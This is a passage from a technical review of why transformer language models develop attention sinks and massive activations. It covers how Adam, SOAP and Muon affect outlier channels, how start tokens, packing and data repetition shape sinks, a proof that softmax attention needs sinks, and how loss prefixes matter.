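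Adam's stored averages may matter too. In an informal experiment, someone continued training the released GPT-2 small with a fresh optimizer, which reset these averages, and the first token's largest activation dropped from about 3,000 to 1,000. The experiment had no control. The data, the rule for which documents a token could attend to, and possibly the learning rate also differed from the original training, and comparison models trained from scratch with the same code became unstable. Resuming one checkpoint twice on the same data, with and without the saved averages, would show whether the reset was responsible.

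## Shampoo, SOAP, Muon and other matrix-based optimizers

Adam scales each weight's step by that weight's own gradient history. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix instead, so they have no built-in bias toward single channels. Replacing Adam with one of them can greatly weaken outlier channels, but the benefit may be small if Adam still trains the embeddings. There is much less evidence on attention sinks. Sinks persisted in a Muon-trained model with no massive activations, but that model also differed from standard models in other ways.

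### How the updates work

Let $G$ be the gradient of a weight matrix $W$. A common version of Shampoo keeps two running averages, one for the rows of the matrix and one for its columns:

$$L_s = \beta L_{s-1} + (1-\beta)\,G_sG_s^\top, \qquad R_s = \beta R_{s-1} + (1-\beta)\,G_s^\top G_s$$

$$W_s = W_{s-1} - \eta\,L_s^{-1/4}\,G_s\,R_s^{-1/4}$$

Each eigenvector of $L$ or $R$ is a direction that can combine many rows or columns. Shampoo scales the gradient down along directions where past gradients were large and up where they were small.

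Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *SOAP*, showed that a variant of Shampoo is equivalent to running Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, along these eigenvectors. Their own optimizer, SOAP, runs Adam there. If the columns of $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are the eigenvectors, SOAP rotates the gradient, computes Adam's step and rotates the step back:

$$\bar G_s = Q_L^\top G_s Q_R, \qquad W_s = W_{s-1} - \eta\,Q_L\,\mathrm{Adam}(\bar G_s)\,Q_R^\top$$

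Like SOAP, OrthoAdam runs Adam in rotated axes. SOAP computes its rotation from the gradients and updates it during training, while OrthoAdam uses a fixed random rotation.

Muon is simpler. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) gives its update as

$$M_s = \beta M_{s-1} + G_s, \qquad W_s = W_{s-1} - \eta\,\mathrm{NS}(M_s)$$

Any matrix $M$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $V$ contains perpendicular input directions, $U$ contains the matching output directions, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ give how strongly $M$ scales each input direction. Newton–Schulz (NS) approximates $UV^\top$, which keeps the directions but sets every nonzero singular value to 1. Shampoo would take the same step if it used only the current gradient $G$, because the two factors it builds from $L = GG^\top$ and $R = G^\top G$ would cancel $\Sigma$ and leave $UV^\top$.

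A small example shows the difference from Adam. For the first step, with $\eta = 1$ and before subtraction from the weights:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Adam: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Muon: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient has a singular value of 4 along the direction $(1,1)$ and 2 along $(1,-1)$. Adam's step has singular values of 2 and 0, so it loses the weaker direction. Both singular values of Muon's step are 1.

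Muon avoids computing $U$ and $V$, which would be slow. It scales $M$ to an overall size of 1 and then usually applies the same formula five times:

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

*MuonQ* (2026) lists the standard coefficients as $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. Each round changes a singular value $\sigma$ to $a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$ and does not change the singular vectors. Singular values of 1 and 0.01 both end up near 0.70 after five rounds. Others end up somewhat higher, so the resulting singular values are only approximately equal.

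Learning rates for Adam and Muon aren't directly comparable. With learning rate $\eta$, a typical weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix moves by about $\eta/64$ per step under plain Muon but by up to about $\eta$ under Adam. To compensate, some versions of Muon multiply the step by a factor that depends on the matrix's size.

### What the rotation argument predicts

Suppose we rotate the residual stream by a matrix $P$. If a matrix that writes to the stream has gradient $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, its gradient becomes $PG = (PU)\Sigma V^\top$, and Muon's step becomes $PUV^\top$, which is the old step rotated by $P$. Shampoo and SOAP behave the same way because their eigenvectors rotate with the gradient. If one of these optimizers trained every parameter, its updates would not favor aligning large values with single channels.

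Adam usually still trains some parameters. *MuonQ* describes using AdamW for the embeddings and output layer as the standard protocol. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) also used AdamW for the normalization layers of its Portuguese language models. The embedding table writes directly to the residual stream, so training it with Adam could create outlier channels there. A separate normalization gain for each channel also favours the stored axes, whichever optimizer trains it.

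The argument can't be used to predict the length of the first token's vector. Adam may lengthen it by taking full-sized steps even when the gradient is tiny. Muon could have a similar effect, because it steps about as far in a direction with a hundredth of the strongest gradient as in the strongest direction. A Muon-trained model might therefore have a long first-token vector spread over many channels, though this is conjecture. The argument can't be used to predict sinks either, because rotating the residual stream doesn't change attention scores.

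### Adam's settings and SOAP in small models

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, ran the quantization tests described under weight decay and also compared Adam with matrix-based optimizers. They measured outlier channels, not attention sinks. Their main statistic first computes each channel's root-mean-square value $s_j$ over all tokens, then takes

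$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

Its minimum is 1, when all channels are equally large.

Most of the experiments used a pre-norm model with 130M parameters, trained on code. Lowering the peak learning rate from $10^{-3}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ reduced the kurtosis without slowing training. Increasing Adam's $\epsilon$ also reduced it. In a 7B model trained on 6B tokens, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ cut peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but the model learned much more slowly.

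He and colleagues then compared AdamW with SOAP, and Adafactor with a version of it that runs along Shampoo's eigenvectors. In both pairs, the rotated optimizer greatly reduced the kurtosis. The normalization layers in these models had no trainable gains that could create outliers, so the comparisons are a clean test of the rotation argument, at least for outlier channels.

They also trained OPT-125m, a small model with 768 channels, on about 12B tokens from books and Wikipedia. Each row in the table adds one change to the row above, except that the SOAP run sets $\epsilon$ back to $10^{-8}$. The perplexities are for the standard block.

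| Training setup | Kurtosis, standard block | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits | Kurtosis, gated attention | Kurtosis, redesigned block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW baseline | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Without dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| Larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

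The higher-learning-rate run is the fairest comparison for SOAP because only the optimizer differs. Compared with that run, SOAP reduces kurtosis twelvefold in the standard block and by about 40% with gated attention, and improves perplexity. Kurtosis doesn't fully determine how much quantization degrades a model. A larger $\epsilon$ lowered kurtosis in the standard block, but the 8-bit perplexity rose from 59.0 to 216.2.

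It is hard to tell from kurtosis what happened to massive activations. Suppose the first token of every 512-token sequence has one large entry, always in the same channel, and every other entry has size 1. A kurtosis of 61.4 would then mean a large entry of about 390, and a kurtosis of 5.1 would mean one of about 180. The twelvefold drop in kurtosis could therefore reflect a massive activation that only roughly halved. The real figures are averages over layers and include ordinary outlier channels, so this calculation shows only that kurtosis can't separate massive activations from ordinary outlier channels. Kaul and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the first token separately.

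He and colleagues also offer an explanation for the high kurtosis under Adam. Let $X$ contain the vectors of $n$ tokens as rows, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2d\cdot\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

When the tokens' vectors become more alike, the right side grows, so the kurtosis or the correlations between channels must grow too. Rotating the channels changes the split between these two terms on the left side but not their total. In a 1.2B-parameter model trained with Adam, the layer with the highest kurtosis (over 1,000) also had the most similar token vectors. With an optimizer that has no preferred channels, more of this similarity can appear as correlations between channels rather than kurtosis. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses the same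 identity to argue that SOAP produces fewer outliers than Adam, but it studies image-compression models.

### Separating Muon from other changes

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-style models with 1.4B parameters using Muon and two architectural changes. They replaced the separate normalization gains with one shared gain per layer. They also kept Adam for the embeddings but added a trainable matrix after the embedding table and another before the output layer. These matrices can spread any outliers from the embeddings over many channels, and developers can merge them into the neighbouring tables after training.

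To separate the effects of the changes, they trained six models on 100B tokens each. They computed excess kurtosis over all activation values together, so both outlier channels and massive activations can affect it. The last column shows results with weights, activations, and stored keys and values rounded to 4 bits.

| Main optimizer | Optimizer for embeddings | Shared gain | Embedding matrices | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 4 bits |
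|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | no | no | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | 80,000 |
| Muon | Adam | no | no | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 10,000 |
| Muon | Muon | no | no | 361.35 | 11.7 | 800,000 |
| Muon | Adam | no | yes | 703.23 | 12.3 | 114.6 |
| Muon | Adam | yes | no | 66.69 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
| Muon | Adam | yes | yes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Switching from Adam to Muon while keeping Adam for the embeddings, as is usual, reduced kurtosis by only 13%. Training the embeddings with Muon too reduced it by 80%, which supports the idea that Adam can create outliers through the embedding table alone. But the model trained entirely with Muon was still far from outlier-free, and it performed even worse than the Adam model when quantized to 4 bits.

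The shared gain cut kurtosis by 96%, more than any other change to the usual Muon setup. It probably wouldn't have worked as well with Adam. Elhage et al. found that outliers remained in an Adam-trained model with a shared gain. Among the normalization types He et al. tested, kurtosis was highest in an Adam-trained model with no trainable gains. These results suggest that both the optimizer and the gains have to change.

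Park and colleagues didn't train an Adam model with the shared gain and the embedding matrices, which would have tested this directly. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the optimizer's contribution must be separated from that of the architectural changes. The learning rates also differed, at $5\times10^{-3}$ for Adam and $5\times10^{-4}$ for Muon. The two rates aren't comparable across optimizers, but a lower rate for Adam might have reduced its outliers.

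Park and colleagues then trained one standard Adam model and one with all their changes on 1 trillion tokens, using batches of 4M tokens and a weight decay of 0.01. Kurtosis in the modified model stayed low throughout. The paper's headline kurtosis values of 1,818.56 and 0.04 come from the shorter runs. Before quantization, the modified model averaged 44.4 on ten benchmarks, slightly below the Adam model's 45.9. After quantization to 4 bits, the modified model averaged 35.7, while the Adam model fell to 26.5 and scored near chance on several benchmarks.

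Better quantization methods remove much of this advantage. Simple rounding to 4 bits gave perplexities of 14,476 for the Adam model and 45.9 for the modified one. SpinQuant, which rotates a trained model's activations before rounding, gave 14.9 and 13.7. We would expect this if the Adam model's main problem was that its large values were aligned with single channels.

The paper didn't test Shampoo or SOAP because of the time they required. In its setup, Muon trained at 98% of Adam's speed and Shampoo at 76%, and preparing the SOAP training program took at least three hours.

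### Sinks without massive activations

Park and colleagues also looked for massive activations, which they defined as values more than six standard deviations from the mean. Their Adam-trained models had massive activations on delimiters and similar tokens, while the fully modified model had none. The modified model still had substantial attention sinks, according to a threshold test they based on one by Gu and colleagues.

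They don't report a sink ratio, so sinks may have become more or less common than under Adam. But the result shows that a model can have sinks without massive activations, as the DynamicTanh experiment by Sun and colleagues also suggests. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found a similar separation when it added a gate to the attention mechanism. The gate halved the largest hidden values but changed attention to the first token by no more than the variation between random seeds.

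Both models had attention sinks, but their attention scores differed. In the Adam model's sink heads, the queries and keys had large values in a few shared channels, and most ordinary tokens received strongly negative scores. In the modified model, the large values were spread over many channels and the scores were more balanced around zero.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so both patterns can produce the same sink. If the first of 64 tokens has a score of 0 and the others have −5, the first token receives 70% of the attention. Scores of 2.5 and −2.5 give the same result. Park and colleagues suggest that models develop the strongly negative version when training favours concentrated channels, and that sinks don't inherently cause massive activations. Their evidence comes from two models that differ in more than the optimizer.

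### Limiting the size of the weights

Muon controls the size of each update but not of the weights, which can still drift. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, proposed an optimizer that controls both. It rescales each hidden weight matrix so that its largest singular value stays at a fixed $R$:

$$W \leftarrow W\,\frac{R}{\lVert W\rVert_2}, \qquad R = c\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$$

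$d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the matrix's input and output sizes, and $c$ is a constant. The optimizer then takes a Muon-like step that leaves the largest singular value unchanged, apart from small errors that the next rescaling corrects. Because this limits the weights directly, Xie and colleagues removed weight decay from the hidden matrices.

In one comparison, a 1.7B-parameter model was trained on 100B tokens separately with AdamW, Muon and a new optimizer. Under AdamW, the largest attention activations and the root-mean-square of the feed-forward activations reached about 100 times their values under the other two. Activations drifted slightly under Muon and stayed nearly constant under the new optimizer. Muon reached AdamW's final loss in 12% fewer steps and the new optimizer in 19% fewer, even though all three used the learning rate that worked best for AdamW.

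These measurements average absolute activation size across layers, so they don't show whether a few values dominate or activations are larger overall. They therefore can't establish a 100-fold reduction in massive activations as defined here. Xie and colleagues also note that the residual stream remains the main source of outliers, even when the weights are limited. They don't report on attention sinks in the main paper.

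Limiting singular values still leaves room for massive activations. With $c = 1$ and a normalized input, the two projections in a SwiGLU feed-forward block can each put their entire output into the same hidden unit. The product of those outputs can be as large as the number of hidden units. In a model with 2,048 channels and 6,144 hidden units, the last matrix could then write about 3,500 to one channel ($\sqrt{2{,}048 \times 6{,}144}$). Training may never produce a value this large, but the constraint allows it.

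### Measuring sinks after changing only the optimizer

No published study appears to compare sink ratios in language models that differ only in whether they were trained with Adam or Muon. The 2026 work on Muon mostly measures other things. For example, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks and slightly higher kurtosis on a fifth. That experiment fine-tuned existing models, so it can't show how sinks form during pretraining.

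Comparing released models doesn't isolate Muon's effect either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 as pretrained with Muon or a variant, but these models differ from Adam-trained models in data and architecture too. Kimi K2's version also shrinks the query and key weights when attention scores become too large. This probably wouldn't prevent sinks unless the limit were very low, because in a 4,096-token text, a token whose score is only 7.5 higher than the others' receives 30% of the attention.

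The first two rows of Park and colleagues' ablation come closest to the missing experiment, since the two models share the same architecture, data and token budget. Measuring each model's sink ratio, and the largest value and length of the first token's vector, would show whether Muon affects sinks and whether it shortens that vector or only spreads it over more channels.

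## Training data: amount, first token and content

The tokens at the start of each training sequence strongly affect where attention sinks form and how many heads have one. Putting the same token first in every sequence raises a small model's sink ratio from 18% to 74%, and putting it second or third moves the sink there. Sinks fail to form when a model trains on very little unique text, probably because it sees the same text hundreds of times. The effect of the text's content is less clear. One proof shows that some tasks require a simple attention model to have a sink, but it covers only models with one attention head per layer.

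Most of these experiments measured only sinks, so they tell us little about massive activations.

### Unique tokens and repetition

Gu and colleagues trained their small model on between 50M and 5B unique tokens. They kept the batch size and number of steps fixed, so every run processed 20B tokens, and runs with fewer unique tokens repeated them more often. Sinks disappeared as the amount of unique data fell. The table's repeat counts for each run are calculated from these settings.

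| Unique tokens | Passes over the data | Passes by step 1,000 | Passes by step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5B (default) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2.5B | 8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 500M | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| 200M | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 100M | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 50M | 400 | 20 | 40 |

The models trained on 50M or 100M tokens started to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, meaning they kept improving on the training text but not on new text. Their sink ratio stayed below 1%, while in the 5B-token run it kept rising. Gu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data, not overfitting, matters here.

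The timing is weak evidence for this conclusion. In the default run, sinks first appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000, which is also when the small-data models began to overfit. The result rules out the possibility that overfitting destroyed sinks that had already formed, but overfitting could still have stopped them from forming.

It also seems that the amount of data can matter only through repetition. Training on 50M tokens is no different from training on 5B tokens for the first 50 steps, after which the model starts to see the same text again. The most obvious effect of repetition is memorization, so some form of overfitting is probably involved.

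Memorization might prevent sinks by making the first token useful. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, 50M tokens make only about 24,400 sequences. If every pass cuts the text at the same points, the first few tokens are often enough to identify a sequence, and a model that has memorized it can predict the rest from them. Heads could then lower the loss by reading the first token's content instead of using it as a place for unneeded attention. Cutting the text at different points on every pass would be an easy test of this conjecture, and stronger regularization, which delays overfitting, would be another useful one.

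The amount of data is unlikely to prevent sinks for developers with plenty of text. In the 5B run, sinks appear before the model repeats any training data, and Sun and colleagues reproduced both sinks and massive activations with far fewer tokens than the original Llama models were trained on.

### Random and constant tokens at the start

Packing puts an arbitrary token first in most training sequences, but that token still comes from the text and helps to predict what follows. Gu and colleagues removed this connection by replacing the first token with one drawn at random from the vocabulary. In other runs they randomized the second token or both tokens, or put the same token in a fixed position in every sequence. A dash marks a value they don't give.

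| Change to each training sequence | Sink ratio, position 1 | Sink ratio, position 2 | Sink ratio, position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 18.18% | – | – |
| Random token in position 1 | 27.03% | – | – |
| Random token in position 2 | 20.99% | – | – |
| Random tokens in positions 1 and 2 | 1.98% | 14.08% | – |
| Constant token in position 1 | 74.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Constant token in position 2 | 0.00% | 69.03% | 0.00% |
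| Constant token in position 3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 69.64% |

With a random first token, sinks appear in the equivalent of about seven more of the model's 80 heads. This supports the view that a sink token doesn't need to carry meaning. But a lack of meaning isn't enough to attract a sink, since the sink stays on the first token when only the second is random.

In the run with two random tokens, most of the sinks move to the second position. This is harder to explain because the first position keeps its usual advantages. Gu and colleagues don't explain it, and they report one run for each setting. They also found that sinks tend to disappear as the number of random tokens grows.

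A constant token has a much larger effect. Its embedding is the same in every text, so heads can learn to recognize it directly. With ordinary text, the early layers must first turn thousands of different first tokens into nearly the same vector. The sink forms on the constant token even when that token is in position 3, where the tokens in positions 1 and 2 can't attend to it. The usual sink ratio doesn't count these sinks because it only measures attention to the first token.

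Gu and colleagues also placed a learned token before each sequence, much like a constant first token. The learned token acted as a sink in 74.12% of heads and developed massive activations. In another run, they instead gave each head a learned key with a value fixed at zero. This key acted as a sink in 73.34% of heads, but the model had no massive activations. The validation loss was 3.72 in both runs and 3.73 for the standard model.

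The comparison suggests that a sink depends on a reliable key, with or without massive activations. Massive activations make an ordinary first token's vector nearly identical in every text, but the learned token's vector is already identical because it always comes first. Massive activations must therefore have some other cause or use. Chen and colleagues' gradient account could explain them, because a learned token with a sink would also collect large gradients.

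### Packing and start-of-text tokens

Developers have to decide whether every sequence begins with a start-of-text token and whether tokens can attend to other documents in the same sequence. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared several such choices in models with about 120M parameters, each trained on 30B tokens with a context length of 2,048. It measured first-token sinks on 100 texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens each.

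In some models, attention covered the whole sequence, while in others a mask limited it to the current document. When the start token was "always first", every token in the sequence could attend to it despite the mask.

| Attention in training | Start token in training | First token of the test text | Sink ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | none, only end markers | end marker | 65.10% | 2.69 |
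| Whole sequence | none, only end markers | ordinary text | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Whole sequence | always first | start token | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Whole sequence | always first | ordinary text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Same document | none, only end markers | ordinary text | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Same document | before each document | start token | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Same document | before each document | ordinary text | 50.24% | 2.68 |
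| Same document | always first | start token | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Same document | always first | ordinary text | 0.00% | 7.78 |

Sinks form on the first token under every packing method, but the method strongly affects how many heads have one. When the test text starts the way the training sequences did, the sink ratio ranges from 28% to 91% across methods, but the loss barely changes.

A model always trained with a start token in first position comes to depend on it completely. When Barbero and colleagues removed the token, the sinks disappeared and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 (a rise in perplexity from about 15 to 1,900). Performance also dropped sharply when Gu and colleagues removed their learned token.

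Models trained with a start token before each document are affected much less when it is missing. This is probably because packing cuts some documents in two, so many training sequences begin mid-document with no start token, and the model learns to form a sink with or without one.

When there was no start token, restricting each token's attention to its own document lowered the sink ratio from 65.15% to 28.23%. The experiment can't separate two possible explanations. Many documents are shorter than the full sequence, so tokens in this model often have less context, and a shorter context makes sinks rarer. The first token is also more informative at the true start of a document than in the middle of a sentence.

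The advantage of a start token may come partly from making sinks form earlier. Adding the token quadrupled the ratio in Gu and colleagues' model but raised it by only about 40% in Barbero and colleagues' runs, which processed 10B more tokens than Gu and colleagues' model. In Peng and colleagues' 1.4B-parameter models, the advantage had disappeared after 100B tokens.

Released models also differ in how much their attention sinks depend on the start token. Peng and colleagues removed this token from the test text and measured the sink ratio at the first position. The ratio fell from 87.45% to 1.87% in Mistral 7B v0.3, but only from 93.69% to 89.40% in Llama 3.1 8B, where the drop occurred entirely in the first two layers.

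Mistral's sinks disappeared as completely as those in the small models with a fixed start token, but its loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference between Llama and Mistral to sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of earlier tokens. They argue that Mistral's start token fell out of range during training, so the model never learned to form a sink from position alone. This could also explain the loss, because the model would have been trained to predict without the start token. Alternatively, Mistral's sinks may have moved to a later token, which the first-token ratio wouldn't detect.

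### When a head has nothing to do

Whether a head needs a sink may depend on what the data require it to compute. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start token. The start token's value vector is the shortest in their example, so the head's output is then close to zero. This head resembles the one in the Bigram-Backcopy task, which copies after certain characters and is otherwise dormant.

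Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a simple model can't learn this kind of behaviour without a sink. In his task, every sequence contains a start token, one trigger token at a random position $j$, and ordinary tokens. Each token's vector indicates which of the three kinds it is. Trigger and ordinary tokens also contain random numbers, their content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token. Everywhere else, it must output zero:

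$$y^{(i)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)} & \text{if } i = j \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The main theorem covers a model with a single softmax attention layer. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with a worst-case error below $\eta$ satisfies

$$\Pr\left(A_{i,1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i \ne j\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

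A model that solves the task almost perfectly must give nearly all of its attention to the start token at every position except the trigger.

The proof is by contradiction. Let $V$ be the combined value and output matrix, which maps a token to the head's output for it. Suppose an ordinary token gives a noticeable share of its attention to other ordinary tokens. Its output must still be close to zero, so $V$ must map those tokens close to zero.

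But $V$ is the same matrix at the trigger, where their content has to get through. Take two such tokens, $z$ and $z'$, with different content, and put each between the start token and the same trigger token $t$. For the first sequence, the output at the trigger is

$$A_{3,1}\,Vx^{(1)} + A_{3,2}\,Vz + A_{3,3}\,Vt$$

The first two terms are close to zero, and the third always points along $Vt$, so replacing $z$ with $z'$ can change the output only along $Vt$. The correct answers for $z$ and $z'$ differ by $\tfrac12(z-z')$. Ran-Milo chooses the two tokens so that this difference points partly in another direction, which means the model must get at least one of the two answers wrong.

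ReLU attention can solve the same task exactly without attending to the start token, because its weights can all be zero. The proof extends to other kinds of attention if the weights always add up to at least a fixed positive amount and adding a token never increases the weight on another token. Softmax-1 doesn't meet the first condition, which is consistent with Kaul and colleagues' finding that softmax-1 removes most sinks.

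For models with several layers, the theory guarantees only that at least one layer has a strong sink for at least one ordinary token. It leaves out feed-forward blocks, normalization and the residual stream, so it makes no prediction about massive activations.

The proof also assumes one head per layer, and two heads can avoid the sink. Suppose that at every ordinary token, both heads average all tokens so far except the start token, but with opposite signs, so their outputs cancel. At the trigger, the second head instead attends to the start token, whose value is zero, so only the first head's average remains. This solves the task as accurately as required, and ordinary tokens never attend to the start token. Real transformers have many heads per layer, so the theorem doesn't prove that they need sinks.

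Training seems to produce sinks anyway. Ran-Milo trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens. In the one-layer softmax model, the start token received almost all of the attention at every position except the trigger, with hardly any variation across 1,000 test sequences. Every head had a strong sink in a model with two layers and two heads per layer. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, some heads had strong sinks but at least one had almost none. None of the ReLU models developed sinks.

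These results suggest that training data should produce more sinks if they often require heads to do nothing but occasionally to act. If a head gives the first token all of its attention when inactive and none when active, its average attention to that token equals the share of tokens for which it is inactive, and it would count as having a sink if that share exceeded 30%. A head that responds only to apostrophes would be inactive for far more than 30% of tokens.

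The theorem can't show how often the trigger must occur, because it uses the largest error on any possible input. Normal training minimizes the average error, which a rare trigger might affect too little for the model to learn it. A very common trigger might leave too few idle positions for a sink. Each of Ran-Milo's sequences contains exactly one trigger. Varying the number would test whether trigger frequency affects the strength of sinks.

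### Token frequency and outlier channels

An earlier explanation linked unusually large values to how often tokens occur in the training data. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in missing words and let every token attend to those before and after it. Each model has two outlier channels, identified mainly by their unusually large normalization parameters. Disabling both in BERT lowered its accuracy on a sentence-comparison task from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random channels had no effect.

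Tokens that were common in the training data had larger values in these channels. Tokens with large values tended to receive more attention from other tokens. In an example from one layer of BERT, disabling the channels removed the pattern in which most tokens attend to the same few tokens.

Puccetti and colleagues tested whether token frequency causes outliers by training three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. The first model's training data had a separator token after every sentence. The second model's data had one only at the end of each 256-token sequence, which made separators about ten times rarer. The third model's data had one after every sentence, but rare tokens replaced half the occurrences of common ones.

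| Training text | Accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier channel |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common tokens partly replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Replacing common tokens made the model much less dependent on its outlier channels, which supports the frequency explanation. But it also filled the text with errors and produced a worse model, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could account for part of the effect. Making separators rarer increased the dependence, which fits the explanation poorly. Puccetti and colleagues suggest this happened because that model had only one outlier channel. The experiment measures how much the model depends on a channel, not how large the channel's values are.

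The link to frequency has held up in newer models, at least for outlier channels. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier channels in the last layer of many modern language models help them predict common words. This is compatible with the evidence on Adam, since the optimizer could explain why large values gather in single channels, and token frequency could explain what the model uses those channels for.

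However, token frequency is a poor explanation for massive activations on the first token. Sun and colleagues found that nearly every token in the vocabulary, including rare ones, develops them when it comes first.

### Test text and the training mix

The kind of text given to a trained model has little effect on its overall sink ratio. Gu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B on 100 samples from each of the 17 parts of the Pile, which include legal opinions, emails, mathematics and computer code. Sink ratios were similar across the 17 parts at the usual threshold of 0.3, with small differences at 0.4.

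Massive activations appear similarly stable. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traced the first token's largest activation through models with 1.3B parameters, most of which replace softmax attention with a more efficient mechanism in most layers. The pattern across layers looked much the same for encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, mathematics problems, code and multilingual text. The comparison used representative inputs and shows the shape of the pattern better than small differences in size.

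Translation models can have equally stable sinks. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that, in four African languages, the end-of-text token received 78% to 87% of the attention from the output to the source text. These models read the whole source text before translating, so their sink doesn't have to be on the first token.

The training mix could still affect attention sinks. A model trained on both prose and code might have the same sink ratio on each, but a different one from a model trained only on code. Gu and colleagues' data experiments changed the amount of text and the opening tokens, not the share of code or the languages. Individual heads can also behave differently on different types of text even when the overall ratio stays the same. For example, one head in LLaMA 2 7B is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on code. Training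 otherwise identical models with different shares of code, and testing them all on the same prose and code, would show whether the training mix affects how many heads develop attention sinks.

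## The loss function and the positions it covers

Attention sinks depend on which predictions count towards the training loss, as well as on the text. Dropping every prediction before position 1,024 from the loss lowered a 7B model's sink ratio from 46.0% to 13.0% and increased its largest activation tenfold. But sinks may have been measured only in the first 64 tokens, where this model was never trained to predict anything. Dropping just the prediction made at the start-of-text token has smaller and less consistent effects.

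One formula covers most training losses for language models:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \log p(x_t \mid c_t) + \lambda P$$

Here $w_t$ is 1 if the prediction of token $x_t$ counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise, $c_t$ is the text the model may use to predict $x_t$, and $P$ is an optional penalty, for example on large weights or large activations. In ordinary next-token prediction, $w_t$ is 1 for every token after the first, and $c_t$ is everything before $x_t$.

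The model predicts $x_t$ from its output at position $t-1$. The first token is therefore never a target, but its output is used to predict the second token. In some of the experiments below, the model isn't trained to predict the second token either.

### Prefixes and attention windows

Gu and colleagues trained models with a prefix, which is a stretch of $p$ tokens at the start that the model reads but doesn't have to predict:

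$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=p+1}^{C} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Ordinary training corresponds to $p=1$. With $p=5$, the sink still formed on a single token, but that token could be any of the prefix tokens, not only the first. The massive activations appeared on whichever token became the sink.

A prefix model changes both the loss and the attention mask, so its results don't by themselves show that sinks go to tokens the model doesn't have to predict. In the usual design, prefix tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so the first token no longer attends only to itself. It loses its main structural advantage at the same time as the loss stops covering the other four prefix tokens. Dropping the same predictions while keeping the ordinary causal mask would separate the two changes.

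If the prefix tokens do mix freely, the result also complicates the account of how massive activations form. In standard models, attention applies the same fixed map to the first token in every text, which moves the token to the direction that triggers massive activations. Attention would not apply a fixed map to any of the prefix tokens, yet one of them still develops massive activations, so the model would need some other way to single out a token.

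Gu and colleagues also limited each token's attention to a window of $w$ tokens, which shrinks the context $c_t$ to the last $w$ tokens before $x_t$. Tokens whose window included the first token still used it as a sink. Later tokens, whose windows excluded it, didn't use the oldest token in their window as a sink instead. Gu and colleagues saw the same in Mistral-7B.

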